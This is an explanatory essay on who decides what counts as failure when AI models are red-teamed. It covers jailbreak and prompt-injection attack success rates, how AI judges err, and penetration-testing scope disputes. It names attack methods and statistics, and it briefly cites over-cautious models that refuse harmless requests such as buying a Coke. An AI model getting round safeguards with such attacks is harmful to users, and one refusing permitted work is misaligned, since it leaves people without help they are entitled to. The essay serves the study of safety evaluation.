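# Who decides what counts as a failure when AI systems are red-teamed

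## What red-teaming is and where the line between pass and fail is drawn

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. The red team plays the adversary. An army officer commands the enemy's side in a war game, a security consultant breaks into a client's network, and a tester coaxes an AI model into writing something it should refuse to write. Red-teaming has become one of the main ways to check AI models before and after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, describes it as a pillar of risk assessment and adds that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

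### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began to use red teams against classified computer systems, and by the 1990s companies could hire "tiger teams" to attack their systems. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red-teaming has lost part of the military practice, because military red teams questioned the assumptions behind a plan, whereas AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model.

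*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fool a classifier. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, "red-teaming" came to include provoking a model into hateful, false or dangerous output. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked the largest language models at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). That October President Biden signed an executive order, since rescinded, that made red-teaming part of federal AI policy. Its definition of red-teaming covered "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) objected that this definition left open which behaviours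 testers should look for and who besides the developer should have a say.

Computer security testers had rarely needed to ask what counts as a failure. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a team that a bank hires to break into its vault, which either opens the door or does not. The bank still has to choose whether it is more worried about people who pick locks or people who talk their way in, but after that the result is clear. Tests of a chatbot have no such clear result. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that a traditional security flaw is usually reproducible and easy to rate for severity. A chatbot's harmful answer may appear on one run and not on the next, and testers need a detailed policy to decide that it is harmful.

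Red-teaming also differs from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so anyone can run it on two models and compare them. Its makers decide what counts as harm when they write the questions, so it can measure only harms they already had in mind, while a red team may find new ones. The distinction has become less clear because many teams now use software to launch attacks in bulk and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats such exercises as a form of measurement.

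Red-teaming can prove that a system has weaknesses but not that it has none, as CSET (2025) stresses, so it cannot end in a pass. An audit compares a product or an organisation with a written standard and ends in a verdict. But early in 2026 nobody was yet carrying out standardised external audits of whether AI developers keep to their own safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

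Several parties have a stake in where the line falls. The developer builds the system and is usually the party under test. The tester attacks it, and may be an employee, an outside expert, a crowdworker, a volunteer or another AI model. The judge, a person or a piece of software, decides whether the system's answer counts as a failure. Sometimes the tester is also the judge. For example, the crowdworkers whom Anthropic once told to "make the AI behave badly" also assessed the answers. Users live with the product, and regulators write the rules for it, often knowing little about how the tests were run. Developers tend to care about reproducible results and policy staff about legal and reputational risk, while users from marginalised groups may care most about misgendering or coded hate speech, which formal tests seldom cover, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia,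 Wan and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

### Seven decisions and one wrong dose

A test's failure criterion is the rule for which behaviours count as failures. It is rarely set out in one place. It results from a series of decisions, often made by different people, and an invented case shows how those decisions combine.

A company builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A father tells it that his daughter weighs 22 pounds and has a fever, and asks how much paracetamol syrup to give her. The chatbot treats the 22 as kilograms and confidently states a dose more than twice the right one.

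Whether a red-teaming exercise reports this depends first on its objective. Commercial developers may worry about false or banned content in a product, while security agencies may worry about harm to a whole society. Testers turn the objective into a threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, what resources they have and what counts as their success. If the company wants to know whether a malicious user could extract instructions for poisoning someone, the threat model excludes the father, because he means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues see this gap in most AI safety research, which assumes an attacker. They think the same harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who never went looking for it.

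Even if the objective covers honest users, the scope, which lists what testers may attack and by which methods, can still exclude the father's case. The fault may be in the app around the model, which strips the unit from his message before passing it on. CSET writes that most exercises test a model in isolation from the product that contains it. Testers with access only to the model would type "22 pounds", get a correct answer and miss the fault. There is good reason to limit the scope this way, since testers have little time and a whole product is much harder to test than one model.

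Somebody also has to define harm. If the list covers only weapons, hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, a wrong dose fits none of the categories, and the company may treat it as an accuracy problem for another department. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, write that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but much more rarely explain how they decide what is harmful. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming prompt sets, most of them doctoral students, and found that those who reused a set often adopted its categories of harm and rarely challenged them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) criticises in-house teams for favouring the developer's classification of harms over one that users might give.

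Even when the definition of failure includes bad medical advice, testers find the fault only if they send a message that triggers it. If every test prompt gives the child's weight in kilograms, the error never appears. Single-message tests will also miss a version in which the father mentions the weight early on and asks about the dose three messages later, and 19 of the 22 interviewees worked only with single messages. Testers also have to rank harms when they choose prompts. One interviewee mostly used requests for illegal advice, which they considered the "most important and most straightforward" kind, and thought fake news about celebrities was less severe.

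The instructions that testers receive narrow the search in the same way. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions didn't define a harmful response, while others listed categories with criteria for each. The researchers then simulated 22,500 attacks with varying instructions. Naming a different area of harm changed the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for switching models. The study covered only three areas of harm and five main target models, and it used a single AI judge, so these figures may not hold more generally. Still, when a company finds few failures in an area, that result reflects its instructions as well as its model, and it gives no information about areas the instructions left out.

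Even when a test sends the right message and the model replies with the wrong dose, the judge still has to notice the error. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and aids and found that over half of the tools that run tests used AI models to score the answers, and none explicitly provided for human scoring. In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues found such judges dependable for simple tasks like spotting hate speech but less so in medicine, where they turned to specialists. Newer models would probably catch the error in the father's case if asked to check the arithmetic. But a judge whose rubric covers only toxic language will pass an answer with the wrong dose if it is polite, well organised and ends with advice to consult a doctor.

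The severity threshold comes next. It is the amount of harm below which a finding does not count as serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the frameworks that large developers have published for their gravest risks, and shows that they concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In OpenAI's framework, the "High" tier starts where a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. One child's overdose falls far below that. OpenAI may well deal with it under its ordinary product rules, and at least one developer, Cohere, includes harm from non-malicious use in its framework. But an exercise that reports only findings above a catastrophic threshold will not report the father's case.

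Finally, the company decides whether to accept the finding and whether to tell anyone about it. In triage, when the recipient of a report judges whether it is valid and how serious it is, an engineer may close the report, replying that the terms of use warn against relying on the chatbot for doses. Or the engineer may accept the report and fix the app, and the company may then leave the finding out of its published summary.

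An outsider can't tell which of these steps kept the dosing failure out of the published results, but the steps differ in what people inside the company know. If the objective, the scope, the definition or the prompts excluded the case, nobody there ever saw the wrong dose. If the judge passed it, it is in the logs under the wrong label, where a second reader could still find it. If it was dropped at the threshold or in triage, at least one employee knows about it.

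### What the early industry exercises did

Outsiders can see only part of how companies made these choices. The 2024 comparison by Feffer and colleagues gathers much of what was public about the first wave of exercises. The six it covers are Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's tests of two versions of Claude, and the DEF CON event. These cases are historical, since the models are long obsolete.

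A few of the exercises had a narrow goal, such as finding risks to national security. More had a broad one, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, in the hope that testers would try many kinds of harm. But crowdworkers and volunteers with 30 to 50 minutes for a task kept to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Two other exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Only three of the six exercises released examples of the harmful output they had found, though Anthropic released one full set of 38,961 attacks.

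All six exercises turned up harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic tests had missed, but none led to a decision against releasing the model. Feffer and colleagues suspect a conflict of interest, in which an internal team may never recommend blocking a release and an external team willing to do so has no power to enforce its recommendation. The six cases don't settle this, because the developers may have fixed the important problems before release, and their reports often gave too little detail for outsiders to know whether they had.

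### Agreed and contested harms

The same researchers sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk studied. They call a risk "consentive" when people agree on what it is and how dangerous it is, so that no context could make the output acceptable, as with leaked private data. A risk is "dissentive" when people may disagree about its definition or severity, as they do about hate speech or bloody images. Of the papers, 69 dealt with dissentive risks, 19 with consentive risks, 14 with both and 2 with neither.

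Feffer and colleagues conclude that the field spends too much effort on outputs that some people would accept in some contexts, and that over-cautious models are one result. They cite a model that refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. However, counting papers is a rough way to measure effort, and the line between these outputs and agreed harms is open to dispute. Their agreed harms include insecure code and phishing messages, both of which security trainers write on purpose. They concede that real risks lie on a spectrum.

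Judges sometimes cannot decide a contested case. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Any pharmacist would call the father's overdose dangerous, but red-teaming can still miss it at any of the seven steps, because people can agree that an outcome is bad without including it in a test's scope or list of prompts.

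### Three questions

*Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024), an essay written when the executive order was new, raises three questions about any red-teaming exercise. The first is who sets the targets. A system can look free of discrimination merely because nobody told the red team to look for it, while targets that are too exact keep testers from finding anything unexpected. The second is who is on the red team, and why those people were chosen. The essay's example is also a healthcare chatbot, for which an academic lab, a competitor's engineers and advocates for underserved patients would each explore different concerns. The third is what counts as success or failure, and "according to whom". Everyone may agree that leaking a social security number is a failure, but there is less agreement on how toxic a remark is, whether a recipe for a bioweapon would work, or how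 long an attack may run before it counts as failed.

They fear that vague answers let companies certify their own products and control how others could hold them to account. The essay argues this from incentives and offers no data. The third of its three questions is the easiest to test directly, by keeping the model the same, changing the criterion, and seeing how much the result changes.

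## How the failure criterion shapes the result

Two teams can send the same messages to the same model, get the same answers and report different failure rates because they disagree about which answers are failures. We need a more exact definition of the failure criterion to work out how much of a published rate comes from the model and how much from the criterion. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft offer such a definition for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

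### A definition and its stand-in

Their threat model has three parts. The success criterion, *s*, takes a request and the model's answer and returns 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The distribution of attack goals, *D*, defines which harmful requests the test represents and how common each one is. The conditions, *C*, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker may practise on the target beforehand. Once all three are fixed, the one number to estimate is α (alpha), the probability that a goal drawn from *D* gets an answer that is a failure under *s*.

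Testers cannot observe *s* directly, so they use a judge, *J*, in its place. Where a company's usage policy defines failure, *s* is the verdict that an expert on the policy would reach after reading the answer carefully, and no company can pay such an expert to read a hundred thousand answers. Testers also replace *D* with a finite set of prompts. The attack success rate they publish is the share of those prompts for which *J* returned a 1. It is a good estimate of α only if *J* agrees with *s* and the prompts resemble *D*.

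A failure criterion can be badly defined or misapplied. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts an answer as a failure if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this rule without a mistake, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. A judge can also misapply a sensible definition, as when a classifier flags a refusal because it mentions bombs. Better judges fix only the second problem. They may even hide the first, since a judge that agrees with human labellers 99% of the time looks reliable whatever the labellers were looking for. It also makes little sense to speak of a judge's accuracy if nobody has written down the criterion, *s*.

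All this matters most when testers want to compare rates. A tester who wants one example of a dangerous answer doesn't need a distribution or a count, but still needs *s* to recognise the example.

### What a judge's mistakes do to the score

Two numbers describe how a judge errs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. Real failures make up a fraction α of all answers, so the failures it catches add TPR × α to the score. Acceptable answers make up the remaining 1 − α, and false alarms add FPR × (1 − α). So:

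expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge flags 46% of the first system's answers as failures and 60% of the second's. If each system gives 1,000 answers, 500 are real failures. With the first system, the judge catches 380 of these and wrongly flags 80 other answers, for a total of 460 flags (true positive rate 0.76, false positive rate 0.16). With the second, it catches 450 and wrongly flags 150, for a total of 600 (true positive rate 0.90, false positive rate 0.30). The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system, but they are mostly misses on the first and mostly false alarms on the second. This difference alone makes the first system look 14 points safer.

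False alarms inflate the measured failure rate most when real failures are rare, as they are in a well-defended model. Suppose that 1% of answers are real failures, and that a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the acceptable answers. The measured rate is then 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged answers are acceptable.

Some evidence suggests that judges err differently from one system to the next. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), whose results Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, noticed that their judges often misclassified a harmless style of answer from Claude 2.1 as a failure, which rarely happened with other models. They also scored attacks on two other Claude models with two judges. The attacks' success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under an AI judge, which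 reversed the order.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the problem on a larger scale. Human labellers rated 6,642 answers that four open models had given under attack, and the researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four widely used safety judges. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right little more than half the time. Combining their verdicts didn't help much, because on some kinds of request they all made the same mistake. The labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, though. That left out plain refusals, which a judge should usually get right, so the figure measures accuracy only on suspicious answers. The four were also specialised judges of an older generation, and today's frontier models may do better.

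If testers know a judge's error rates, they can run the formula backwards:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For each of the two systems above, it gives 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, which is the true rate. People estimate the error rates by labeling a sample of the answers by hand, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to choose the sample to keep the uncertainty small.

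*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, which is when testers need it most. If a judge flags 55% of real failures and 45% of acceptable answers, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of two percentage points in the measured rate becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate. Testers can save labour by estimating the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model, but that assumes the judge errs at the same rates on all of them, and the Claude 2.1 case suggests otherwise. Even a perfect correction only brings the score into line with the human labels, which themselves depend on a criterion for failure.

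### How many tries count

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals an attacker achieves, although the name suggests the share of attacks that work. An attacker may try for each goal once or hundreds of times, and a common rule counts the goal as achieved if any try works. If each try independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *K* tries works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%.

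Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for a rival method called GCG. But they collected 392 answers per request for their own method and only one for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They also sent 160 harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition may account for most of some methods' scores.

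Every extra try also gives the judge another chance to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, there is a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in 392 tries, even against a model that never fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

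Some developers now publish how often attacks succeed when attackers get different numbers of tries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Fable 5.1 does so for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. In a harder test, a trained attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 9.26% of the tries against Fable 5.1 worked, and at least one try worked in 31 of the 40 scenarios. For another model, Opus 5, the figures were 2.68% and 27 scenarios. Fable 5.1 is thus more than three times as vulnerable as Opus 5 when measured by tries, but the two are close when measured by scenarios. Which measure is better depends on the attacker. Anthropic argues that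 real attackers seldom get so many tries, because they don't know the system they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker who can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes needs only one to work.

The formula for repeated tries usually overstates the danger because it treats all goals as equally hard. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every goal had carried the same 4.7% chance, a hundred independent tries would have achieved more than 99% of them. Attackers evidently could not achieve some goals however often they tried. A single score can't show this. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026, only Anthropic's gave prompt-injection rates over repeated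 tries, while OpenAI's gave one score from a different test.

### The same answers under different judges

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see where their criteria came from, then compared different judges on the same answers. Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the scoring model. One judge prompt they reproduce calls for a harmfulness rating from 1 to 5 but contains no definition of harm.

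The researchers used GCG to attack Llama-2 and Llama-3 with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public prompt set. They gave the 1,040 answers to eight judges: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand, and counted 4.2% of Llama-2's answers and 5.0% of Llama-3's as failures. The judges' failure rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, both for the same 520 Llama-3 answers.

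The two judges at the extremes also disagreed about which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier, which checks whether an answer is a clear instance of the requested behaviour, gave Llama-2 a failure rate of 4.4% and Llama-3 one of 1.9%. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A paper that used the first would recommend Llama-3 and a paper that used the second would recommend Llama-2, while the hand labels and the other six judges found little between them. (The HarmBench gap isn't statistically significant once one allows for the number of comparisons.)

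Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of harm. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 hand-labelled failures, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. Another part is error. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the hand labels did not count as failures, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool checks an answer without the request, and it apparently treated the mention of a bomb as harmful. Different ideas of harm therefore explain only part of the spread from 1.9% to 7.7%.

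The failure rate also depended on the cutoff. One of the GPT-4o judges rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting every answer with a score of 3 or more as a failure gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only the 5s gave 1.3%. With a second judge, which used a scale from 0 to 10, changing the cutoff hardly affected the rate because most answers got a score at one end of the scale or the other.

For most answers the choice of judge made no difference. All eight judges agreed that 918 of the 1,040 answers were not failures and that 10 were. But they split on the other 112, which included most of the answers that decide the score (39 of the 48 hand-labelled failures). All eight found that a second attack, refusal-direction ablation, worked far better than GCG, with success rates of 66% to 97%. That gap is large enough to hold whichever judge is used, but the small gaps between well-defended models, which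 developers and their customers care about, may depend on the judge.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is limited because one person both wrote the criterion and did the labelling, and because the models, the prompt set and GPT-4o are all old. They treat the hand labels as one explicit reference, not as the truth.

Newer models and judges show the same sensitivity. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and sent every answer that an automatic scorer had flagged to a panel of five AI judges from different companies. Of 6,840 such answers, the strictest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, called 20.0% harmful, while GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% harmful. Franco's headline rule counted an attack as successful if at least four of the five judges agreed, but he also published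 the rates under every other rule:

| Judges who must call the answer harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Of the three models, Fable 5 does best under every rule. Opus 4.8 does worst when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 does worst when the rule requires three or more. The attacks and answers are the same in every row. The bottom row probably reflects Gemini 3.8 Flash more than the panel, since a unanimous vote requires the strictest judge to agree. Franco had no large human audit to show which rule is closest to the truth. He also used a different attacker model on Fable 5.1 than on the other two, so the size of its gap to them is uncertain.

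The results also depend on whether an empty response counts as safe. In his data, Fable 5 returned an empty response, which no judge can call harmful, to about 44% of the attacks. Under an attack called TAP, 5.0% of all attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, the rates were 9.7% and 10.1%. The first pair of figures is more useful for estimating how much harmful text a model will produce, and the second for understanding how it behaves when it engages with a request. Under another attack, PAP, excluding empty responses made almost no difference.

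### Complying with a request and causing harm

Many of these disagreements come from a choice between two criteria for failure, whether the model did what the request told it to do and whether the answer could hurt anyone. Early jailbreak studies used a crude version of the first criterion and counted any answer that did not open with a refusal phrase as a failure. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) objects that an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless to an attacker. Classifiers that look for harmful content can instead flag an answer that is full of abuse but does not address the request.

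In one example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. Under the list of refusal phrases, this counts as a successful attack, though a human reader may well decide it could not mislead anybody. In another case, the model agrees to a request for bomb-making instructions and then supplies a recipe for a sauce.

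*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) sets a much stricter standard. An answer counts only if it is relevant to the harmful request, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. This excludes the jokes and the sauce, as well as confident instructions that would fail in practice. The paper acknowledges that its standard may miss answers the model should have refused, and presents it as an addition to tests of refusal.

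The case for counting compliance as failure is strongest when the stakes are high. A model that gives weapon instructions with faulty chemistry has still failed to refuse, and its more capable successor may get the chemistry right. Compliance is also easier to judge than consequences. Deciding whether instructions would work takes expertise, and Wan and colleagues found that even a written criterion depends on what the labeller can verify. A programmer can tell whether malicious code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. The case for judging consequences is that compliance counts include many jokes and answers drawn from general knowledge, and training a model to lower such a count can add to the over-caution that Feffer and colleagues criticised.

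Wan and colleagues used a rule that depends on severity. They counted a response about hacking, weapons or serious violence as a failure if the model agreed and supplied steps, even if the steps would not fully work. They counted fake news or insults only if the text could cause harm. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted compliance as a failure in every case, so even the corrected rates in that study include instructions that would not work. Neither choice is a mistake, but the two studies' "human-verified" rates measure different things.

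Companies under test have a stake in the choice of criterion. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher said he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest held only general information from public sources, with "no meaningful uplift for real-world harm". Anthropic was applying a consequence criterion, but a tester who counts compliance could classify the same outputs as failures without disputing any of the facts.

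The compliance criterion does not apply to the father who asks about paracetamol syrup, because the chatbot should answer him. Only a criterion based on consequences can count the wrong dose as a failure.

### Prompts that break no rule

A failure criterion can miss failures, but it can also be too broad and count acceptable behaviour as failure. Chu and colleagues (2024) wrote 160 prompts meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. They reported that jailbreaks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities.

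Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They concluded that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two. Many of the prompts only asked whether the model could do something forbidden. One asked whether it could generate campaign materials based on the interests of various demographic groups. Llama 3, whose answers Chu and colleagues had published as examples, answered that it could, requested details, and appeared to treat the question as one about marketing. The one prompt for which complying would clearly violate the policy asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and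 Llama 3 refused to answer it.

Other categories had similar problems. "Adult Content", for example, included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In some categories, 80% to 94% of the prompts "succeeded" without any jailbreak, which may mean only that the model was right to answer them.

Microsoft employs all six of these critics and sells OpenAI's models, so it has some interest in a narrow reading of what counts as a violation. The critics do print every prompt with their reasons, so readers can disagree with specific judgments. Under the policy, users could not "perform or facilitate" the banned activities, and much depends on how "facilitate" is read. If general advice on running a campaign counts as facilitating campaigning, most of the borderline prompts become violations, and the original result looks much better.

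The choice of prompts also undermines comparisons between kinds of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a model may be given a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech, so a higher failure rate on one would be little evidence of where the model is weak. Scores for a single kind of harm can also change with the test material. When Opus 5 was released, attackers on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time within fifteen tries, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September 2026 Anthropic gave 4.8% for the same model and number of tries, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. It had also begun to let an older model answer some of the requests in these tests, so the new material may not explain the whole rise.

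## Scope in penetration testing and the disputes over it

In a penetration test, hired testers imitate real intruders to find ways around the defences of a network, an application or a building. They usually look for several small weaknesses that together get them further than any single one would. Before the first attack, the security firm and its client routinely agree in writing on the scope of the test, which sets out what the testers may do. Anyone who reads the agreement can therefore see what it leaves out.

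### How the two sides agree on a scope

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a penetration test into four phases. In the planning phase, the parties set goals and rules, and the client's management approves them. In the discovery phase, testers map the network and compare the software they find with lists of known flaws. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those flaws. A successful attack often reveals more of the network, so the testers return to discovery. The reporting phase runs alongside the other three and ends with a list of weaknesses, a risk rating and advice on repairs.

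Scope is set during the planning phase, which practitioners describe in detail in *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES). The client first answers a questionnaire about why it wants a test, whether a regulation requires one, how many machines it covers and how far testers should go once they gain access. If the test includes a building, the client also has to say whether the guards carry weapons and whether testers may pick locks.

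At a scoping meeting, the client then names the targets, usually as domain names or IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network). Some clients prefer to name no targets and let the testers find the network themselves, as a real attacker would. PTES treats that as the ideal but puts the legal risk first, since testers could break into a machine and only then learn that it belongs to a hospital. Testers therefore check that the client owns every target. A client cannot consent for its cloud provider or web host, so those companies must give their own permission.

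Scarfone and colleagues recommend a written list of systems that testers must not touch, such as a payroll database the client considers too important to risk. The rules of engagement set the hours, the emergency contacts, the forbidden actions and what testers should do if they find a real intruder. The parties also agree on how testers will prove a break-in without reading private records, for instance with a screenshot of a file's permissions. Finally, the client signs an authorization to test. After that, testers need specific approval, normally in writing, to depart from the plan.

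The client's control has at least one firm limit. Under PTES, testers who find illegal material such as child pornography must report it to the police before telling the client, and must not take direction from the client about it.

### Why tests have limits, and what the limits hide

Most of what a penetration tester does would be a crime without the owner's consent. Limits also protect the client's business, because testers use real attacks on live systems and even experienced testers cannot rule out a crash. They also tie the price to the work. PTES gives the example of a client that pays $100,000 for a test of a hundred addresses, or $1,000 each. A business-critical application may have only one address but take far more than $1,000 worth of work to test properly, and a firm that undercharges is tempted to do an incomplete job.

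Each kind of limit also leaves something untested. If the payroll database is excluded, nobody learns whether a weakness elsewhere leads to it. Clients can protect a live system by letting testers attack a copy, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that the copy's settings usually differ from the original's, so testers may miss flaws that only the original has.

Clients often restrict deception too. A test may include "social engineering" (tricking employees into giving away passwords or opening doors), but under PTES the client should approve the cover stories in writing. Real attackers do well with emails about pornography, Viagra and free iPods, but many companies won't let a consultant send those to their staff. Their tests won't show whether employees who ignore a more tasteful fake email would click on one of these.

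Time also constrains testers, who get a fixed window, often at night, while an attacker can wait for months. Scarfone and colleagues add that administrators who know a test is coming sometimes tighten their settings and restore the old ones afterwards. They suggest unannounced tests as a remedy.

Zeltser, a security executive, argues in *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* that scope often follows the client's organisation chart rather than risk or cost. Many tests cover only web applications or only network services, because different teams maintain the two, pay for tests from different budgets and take the blame for different problems. He discusses a question from another tester, Jake Williams, about whether a test that excludes web applications should also exclude a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, that lets an attacker run commands on the server.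 One way to decide is to ask whether the client is responsible for patching the flaw, but Zeltser finds this answer unsatisfying. An attacker can exploit the flaw regardless of who is responsible for patching it. Zeltser would rather have the teams pool their budgets for one combined test, and he cites Williams's practice of reporting every flaw he finds, even those out of scope.

All of this advice is based on practitioners' experience rather than counts of missed flaws, so it shows how a scope can narrow the findings but not by how much.

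### The 2006 argument about fraud

In May 2006, subscribers to SecurityFocus's Penetration Testing mailing list argued about whether a client should be able to limit a test. A subscriber who called himself mr.nasty called such limits "as absurd as legally shredding audit papers". He reasoned that penetration tests feed into financial audits, which shareholders rely on to judge whether a company is sound. If the company limits the test and doesn't tell anyone, shareholders will believe that its systems passed a harder test than they did. He considered that fraud, and wanted companies to publish their rules of engagement.

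Ivan Arce (2006), chief technology officer of the security firm Core Security Technologies, replied that he couldn't follow the logic. He wrote that a precise scope lets both sides estimate cost and time, and shows the tester where to focus, how deep to go and how much breadth the client doesn't want. A broader test on the same budget has to be shallower. Two days later, Arce added that to set a scope, both parties have to agree on what is important and valid. They could agree that "anything goes", but unless they knew each other well, they would struggle to judge what the work should cost or what it was worth.

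Michael Sierchio (2006), an independent consultant, saw a clear scope as protection against a different kind of fraud claim. He said that in some US states a client can sue a tester for "fraud by exceeding the scope of consent", and that the legal costs could bankrupt a consultant who did nothing wrong.

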